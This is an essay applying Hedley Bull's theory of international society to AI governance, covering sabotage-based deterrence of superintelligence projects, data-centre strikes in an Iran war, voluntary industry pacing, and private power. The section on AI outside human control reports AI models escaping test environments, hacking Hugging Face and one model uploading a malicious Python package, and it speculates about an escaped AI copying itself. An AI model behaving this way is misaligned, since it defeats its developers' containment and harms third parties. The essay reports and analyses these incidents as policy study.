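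War can do these things only within limits, and Bull called it "unimaginable apart from rules". In the modern system only states may lawfully wage it, so pirates and private armies are criminals. States may fight only for accepted reasons, since 1945 mainly self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council. They must spare civilians and prisoners and keep the fighting out of neutral countries.

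Bull did not judge wars by the just war tradition because, according to Williams, he distrusted its basis in natural law, the idea that everyone can discover the same moral rules through reason. If we follow Bull, we should ask which attacks on AI projects states would accept as legitimate, rather than whether they are universally just.

Bull thought nuclear weapons had greatly narrowed the uses of war. Two nuclear powers could destroy whatever they were fighting over, so they could hardly go to war for trade or territory, though they might still fight for their own security. Smaller states went on fighting, and the great powers relied more on threats.

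### Deterrence by sabotage

In Bull's account, one state deters another when it threatens to punish a step the other might otherwise take, and the other holds back because it believes the threat. A bluff can therefore deter as well as a real threat if it is believed. Bull credited mutual nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent nuclear war, but he thought new technology could upset it and that it offered little protection against a war that began by accident.

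The leading proposal to apply deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a government tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every government would expect this, none would have much reason to try. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

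Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore does not require a secure retaliatory force, or even that the victim know who carried out the sabotage.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have pointed out that the difference also creates a problem. A government whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives its project up, so it may as well try. Suppose that it values dominance at 20 times the project's cost. If it risks only that cost, it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Fear of a wider war would lower that figure, so the threat of sabotage deters more when it carries a greater risk of war.

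Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This defence is reasonable, but it describes a scheme that would slow a race rather than prevent it.

### What the threat depends on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, know which step would provoke an attack, reach the target, and keep the exchange from turning into a general war.

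Visibility has drawn the most detailed criticism. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why governments may misjudge a rival's progress:

- Counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.
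- A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories do the work, often at several sites.
- Spies who look for warning signs can also steal methods, so the other side may treat their presence as hostile.

False alarms could be common even if the spies were good. Spies watching 100 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, might recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 5 per cent of the time. On average they would raise about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so roughly 85 per cent of their alarms would be false.

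Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it is dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They want governments to reduce the danger through inspections and regular talks. They are right that governments would spy on each other and prepare sabotage even without a doctrine. Still, a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could make officials more willing to act on weak evidence.

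*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes as its threshold an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy rather than only assisting people. By late 2026 this boundary was hard to find. AI agents already did some research tasks unaided, and a developer could move from assisted to autonomous research by removing human approvals one at a time, without outsiders necessarily noticing when it crossed the threshold.

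David Abecassis, who helped draft the superintelligence treaty, also objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections would allow governments to set earlier thresholds. They add that a threshold need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no one seems willing to test the threshold. But a change in how a laboratory organises its research is much less obvious than a cyberattack that blacks out a country.

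Unlike Bull's other institutions, the threat of sabotage can stop a company whose own government refuses to do so. The largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. However, a developer that keeps a copy of its model elsewhere can resume training after an attack. Security may also improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects came to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

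MAIM's supporters therefore advise governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. This advice conflicts with efforts to keep powerful models away from criminals. The protocol that American and Chinese officials discussed in Beijing would presumably ask developers to guard their models better, and many of those defences would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

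Limiting escalation is the hardest condition to meet because the victim decides how serious an attack was. A Chinese missile that hit only servers in Virginia would still be an attack on American soil. Arnold also warns that each government may try to strike first because it expects the other to strike. Hendrycks and his colleagues hope to avoid this by having governments discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that each side can recognise a limited response. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

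### Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked dangerous projects before. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An AI developer that survived sabotage might similarly work in smaller, better hidden sites, where outsiders would find it harder to detect the next danger.

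Stuxnet, a computer program that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It shows that a state can sabotage a heavily guarded project without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines within months, and its engineers apparently did not know at first why the centrifuges were failing. The attack delayed Iran's work, but it conveyed no threat and so could not deter anyone in Bull's sense until Iran discovered it.

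In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors. The deal restrained its nuclear programme more than Stuxnet had, until the United States left it in 2018. Supporters of MAIM could fairly say that fear of an attack helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though economic sanctions probably mattered more.

The attacks on Iraq and Iran are weak evidence about a conflict between great powers, since neither country had nuclear weapons and both were far weaker than their attackers. China in the early 1960s is a closer comparison. American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities, and in July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. The United States held back even though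 it was overwhelmingly stronger and knew roughly where the facilities were. A government facing a nuclear-armed rival would have more reason for caution, unless it feared superintelligence much more than Johnson feared a Chinese bomb.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that MAIM resembled the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, partly over its nuclear programme. Iran has thus become an example of how hard it is to keep preventive attacks limited.

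### Data centres in the Iran war

That war also brought the first well-documented military attacks on commercial data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports further damage in Bahrain in March and April, and cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

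*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first strikes interrupted banking and other services. In mid-September Amazon was still unable to restore the Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). An insurer told CNN that owners can do little to harden such buildings against bombs and drones.

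These attacks are good evidence that a state can disable a data centre cheaply and for a long time, but not that doing so restrains AI development. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies and imposing economic costs. There is no public sign that anyone was training a frontier model at the damaged sites, and American developers kept speeding up through the summer.

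The strikes may have affected where companies build. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned complex in Abu Dhabi by September, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. But a company that avoids the Gulf can build in a safer country, so the danger may move AI development without reducing it.

Iran did try to justify its attacks, as Bull would expect of a state that recognises rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Iran gave two reasons for the July attack. CNN reports that Iran accused Amazon of providing cloud services for American military intelligence. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran called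 the attack a response to American strikes on the site of an unfinished nuclear power plant, a reason that would apply whatever Amazon's computers were doing.

Just Security explains that the March justification fails because attackers must establish that a building is a military target before they strike it, and may not strike it to find out. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Nobody has shown publicly that these centres met both conditions, and an expert quoted by Euronews (2026) thought they were very likely purely civilian.

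The same test would make it hard to justify destroying a frontier training run. The law counts both present and planned military use, but Just Security notes that planned use must be close to certain. A company training a general-purpose model may serve both hospitals and armies, and may not yet know what the model can do. An attacker would have to argue that superintelligence is a weapon whatever its owner intends.

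American legal doctrine makes American data centres more exposed to attack. The United States and Israel hold that military use can make an entire indivisible building a lawful target, and that an attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss. If the American military runs AI models in a shared commercial data centre, China could cite the American view in a war to justify attacking the building.

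### Enforcement or coercion

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Bull's history gives them some support, because states have long fought to preserve the balance of power. But he also recognised that preserving the balance may seem to require a preventive war that the law forbids. Israel claimed self-defence for its attack on Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously.

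Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. That is possible, since governments once had no norms about nuclear deterrence either. Until norms change, a threat of sabotage would be coercion by Bull's standards, even if it prevented a catastrophe. The table applies the four traditional limits on war to AI and suggests what would have to change.

| Limit | Traditional rule | Equivalent for AI sabotage |
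|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Only states wage war | Governments act openly or admit responsibility afterwards, and do not use private hackers |
| For what | Self-defence or action authorised by the Security Council | Both powers accept the same threshold in advance |
| How | Attackers spare civilians and avoid excessive damage | They use the least destructive means and protect staff and public services |
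| Where | Neutral countries stay out of the fighting | They do not attack sites in third countries |

The rule about place may be the hardest to keep. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that cloud computing can spread a state's military capabilities across neutral countries, which may tempt an enemy to attack far from the fighting. A developer could likewise move a training run abroad. UNIDIR also finds that governments and companies have not yet agreed on what to expect of each other when the same data centre serves soldiers and civilians.

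The threshold matters most because it has to apply to whichever state is ahead. If the United States claimed a right to sabotage a Chinese project, it would have to accept that China could sabotage OpenAI or Anthropic on the same grounds. The United States wants to stay ahead, so it is very unlikely to agree. If only the weaker side accepted the rule, sabotage would not count as enforcement.

If the two governments agreed on a threshold and on inspections, they would already have most of a treaty, and sabotage would only be a way of enforcing it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would not accept inspections unless they feared sabotage. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for this view, since the hotline and the test ban followed within a year, but the two sides came close to nuclear war first.

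A more modest rule would require a government to tell the other side what it suspected, perhaps through the incident channel, and wait for an answer before attacking. This could prevent some attacks based on false alarms. It would be least reliable when a government thought its rival was only days from a breakthrough, because waiting for an answer might use up the time it had left to act.

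## How AI development could bypass the society of states

All five of Bull's institutions work through governments, so they would matter much less if power moved elsewhere. In the last part of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull asked whether this was already happening.

### Bull's test for a new Middle Ages

Bull used medieval Europe to picture order without sovereign states. A king in Western Christendom shared authority with his vassals below him, and with the pope and the Holy Roman Emperor above him. In twelfth-century England, for example, a priest accused of murder could claim trial in a church court instead of a royal one. Bull called a modern, secular version of such an order a "new medievalism". It would exist if states shared authority over their citizens with so many other bodies that nobody could sensibly call the states sovereign.

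He looked for five trends in that direction, which *The Death of Belonging?* lists. The last column below applies them to AI.

| Trend | Why states still prevailed in 1977 | Position of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional integration | Members of the European Community kept their own armies | The European Union regulates AI models but leaves military uses to its members |
| Break-up of states | Most separatists wanted a state of their own | Little effect so far |
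| Private violence | Many armed groups also hoped to found a state | Criminals can download capable models |
| Transnational organisations | Companies needed permission to work on a state's territory | A few companies largely decide how fast AI advances |
| Technological unification | Faster communication spread quarrels as well as ideas | People in rival countries use the same models |

Bull thought these trends were awkward for anyone who saw only states in world politics but had not gone far enough to replace the states system. He also doubted that a new medieval order would be an improvement, since the old one had been more violent. *The Rise of a Neo-Medieval Order in Europe* argues that Europe has since moved towards the medieval pattern, because governments there have given up much of their sovereignty without their states breaking up. Phil Williams, a security scholar, goes further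 and thinks that the state is in long-term decline everywhere and that a "New Dark Age" may follow.

Bull's test is whether private groups are gaining importance relative to states. The existence of powerful companies is not enough to meet it, because, as Humphreys recalls, traders, missionaries and mercenaries had always operated alongside states. AI could help private groups gain importance in at least four ways.

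### Companies that set the pace

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman described an emerging "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold the kind of power that once belonged to states. They predicted that a handful of businesses would largely determine the course of AI for the next few years, whatever governments did. Two announcements on 30 November 2026 fit this prediction well.

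Anthropic has adopted safety measures that no law or treaty required. In September 2026, its head, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

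In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a long time in this industry. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that one company's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

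The waiting period shows the limits of voluntary restraint even more clearly. In *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's plan, Parekh (2026) notes that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own. The difference suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to do the same.

OpenAI proposed that AI companies act together. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely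 words the model is choosing among. If a model gives three correct words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and its perplexity is the inverse, 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies would agree not to go below a certain figure until they had the safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

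This exchange resembled an arms control negotiation, except that no government took part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slower race, even if its fears are sincere.

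Private restraint can still lead to public rules. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made much of what they had agreed a condition of its grants. Biologists needed those grants, but AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government would have to impose such rules by law instead.

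The American government has so far preferred to let AI companies police themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also mentions possible future laws.

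When companies set the pace of AI development, international law and great-power management lose most of their influence, because governments cannot bargain over limits they do not impose. The balance of power retains more of its influence. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his company chooses its speed with China in mind, much as a government would.

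### Models that never leave the laboratory

A developer can train a model, use it to do research or write software, and never offer it to customers. Axios reported on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, a precaution that could widen the gap between what it has and what outsiders can see.

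Much of the existing law takes effect too late to cover companies' internal use of AI models. The European Union's AI Act mostly applies to general-purpose models once a company puts them on the market. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, goes further by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A subnational government is therefore doing part of the supervision.

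So far, the overlap between federal and state authority over AI in the United States is the ordinary kind found in any federation, though it looks a little medieval. Congress could override California if it chose to, whereas Henry II could not simply abolish the pope's authority. The overlap may last. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a floor, with American states free to go further.

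Employees may know more about an internal model than any government does. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI researchers and engineers are political actors in their own right, and notes that Google's staff pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Employees have less influence when managers ignore them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

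Secret internal use of AI models does the most damage to the balance of power and to diplomacy, because a rival cannot balance against a model it does not know about and its ambassadors cannot report on it. Domestic law could still strongly constrain developers if it covered training and internal use as well as release. The threat of force also keeps some influence because a secret model runs in a building that an enemy can attack, though the enemy may not know which one.

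### Open models in private hands

Only states may lawfully wage war today, but for centuries governments licensed privateers, private ships that attacked enemy merchants for profit. The main European powers abolished the practice in the Declaration of Paris of 1856, and navies could enforce the ban because privateers needed ports. Hackers who download open-weight models are harder for states to control because they need only a computer.

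Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

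This is fairly strong evidence that AI has spread a useful criminal ability, but much weaker evidence that states are losing control of violence. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, note that Mexican drug cartels had already used malware against journalists, while Hezbollah and Boko Haram had launched cyberattacks on states. Stealing data and encrypting hospital records does great harm, but it doesn't give criminals an armed force. The assessment would change if an open model let a small group make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, because better computer security could not repair the damage.

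Open models also weaken any agreement to slow down, because nobody can recall the copies already in use. Chip controls help little at that stage, since, as Bremmer and Suleyman point out, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The balance of power and the threat of war do the least to restrain criminals. A criminal has no territory to lose, and a government usually cannot retaliate against a country just because a gang lives there. International law and diplomacy are more useful, because police need foreign help to find suspects and obtain evidence. In Hanoi in October 2025, more than 60 governments signed a United Nations convention on cybercrime that provides for sharing electronic evidence across borders. Great-power management could also help if the protocol that American and Chinese officials discussed in Beijing covered open models.

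### An AI outside human control

In 1984 Bull and Watson extended the idea of international society from states to "independent political communities" in general (quoted in Baaz, *International Law in a "New Medievalism"*). An AI that escaped human control would still not qualify as a member, because it would not have consented to any rules and would have no evident interest in the survival of states.

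Governments would have to take an escaped AI's behaviour into account, so by Bull's definitions it could become part of the international system without belonging to international society. Andrew Hurrell, in his foreword to *The Anarchical Society*, mentions Bull's fascination with groups at or beyond the edge of international society, such as pirates and "barbarians". Pirates are the more hopeful comparison, because they wanted money and feared death, so governments could bribe, pardon or hang them. An escaped AI might also need things that people control, such as electricity and chips, which would give governments something to bargain with. But it could copy itself, so destroying one copy would be a weak threat, and nobody would have good reason to trust its promises.

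Some early incidents make this less far-fetched. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. There is no public sign that any of these models went on to operate independently. The incidents show that developers can fail to contain a model, but that is only the first step towards the model becoming an actor that governments would have to deal with.

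Rivalry between states would make them seriously vulnerable to an uncontrolled AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec Empire, largely because thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside him. A government losing a war might similarly accept help from an uncontrolled AI that offered it better weapons. Most of Bull's institutions could not directly constrain the AI, but they could affect whether governments refused such offers. Diplomacy would let governments share warnings, and law could oblige them to disconnect infected networks. Force could destroy the data centres running the AI, if somebody could find them all in time.

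### What governments still control

Companies depend on governments more than the word "technopolar" suggests. A frontier data centre stands on some state's territory and may use as much electricity as a city, so it needs land, permits and a connection to the grid. It also needs advanced chips, which governments already restrict through export licences. Governments can also imprison the people who run the companies. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may breach American antitrust law, so OpenAI's proposal could need official approval.

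Companies have held state-like power before and lost it. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until 1858, when the British government took over after a rebellion. No AI company has an army, and the heads of the leading companies came to the White House in September when Trump wanted their signatures. Amodei is also asking Congress for laws that would bind his own company, which suggests he thinks governments still have power over AI.

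Srivastava and Bullock expect companies and states to become more entangled, through both cooperation and conflict, rather than for companies to replace states. This seems the best description of 2026. Governments want AI for their armies and tax offices, and companies want contracts, chips and protection from foreign rivals. Reis draws on the political economist Susan Strange to argue that states would often rather rely on powerful companies than constrain them. If so, much of the states' apparent weakness is a choice that a government could reverse after an election or an accident.

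However, a government's power may not be enough if the government can use it only slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. A legislature might need a year to pass a licensing law, and by then a dangerous model could be running inside a laboratory or on thousands of private computers.

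### Signs that states had lost control

The clearest evidence that a government has lost control over AI would be a failed order to a developer. A failure to regulate does not show this, because the government may not have tried. For example, Washington might tell a company to stop a training run, and the company might continue it in another country or make the government back down by threatening to withdraw its models. If this happened repeatedly, in more than one country, it would be hard to keep calling those states sovereign over AI. By early December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly given a leading developer such an order, so it was still unknown whether a government could stop one.

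Dependence on an AI company would be harder to notice. If a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces all relied on one company's models, its government might keep the legal right to shut the company down but never dare to use it. Governments could test for this in advance by switching off a supplier's models for a day and seeing which services failed, much as banks test their backup systems.

Loss of control over an AI itself would leave different evidence. Investigators might find copies running on computers that no known person was paying for, and find more after deleting those. Neither the company nor the government could then control the AI, so an order to either would achieve nothing.
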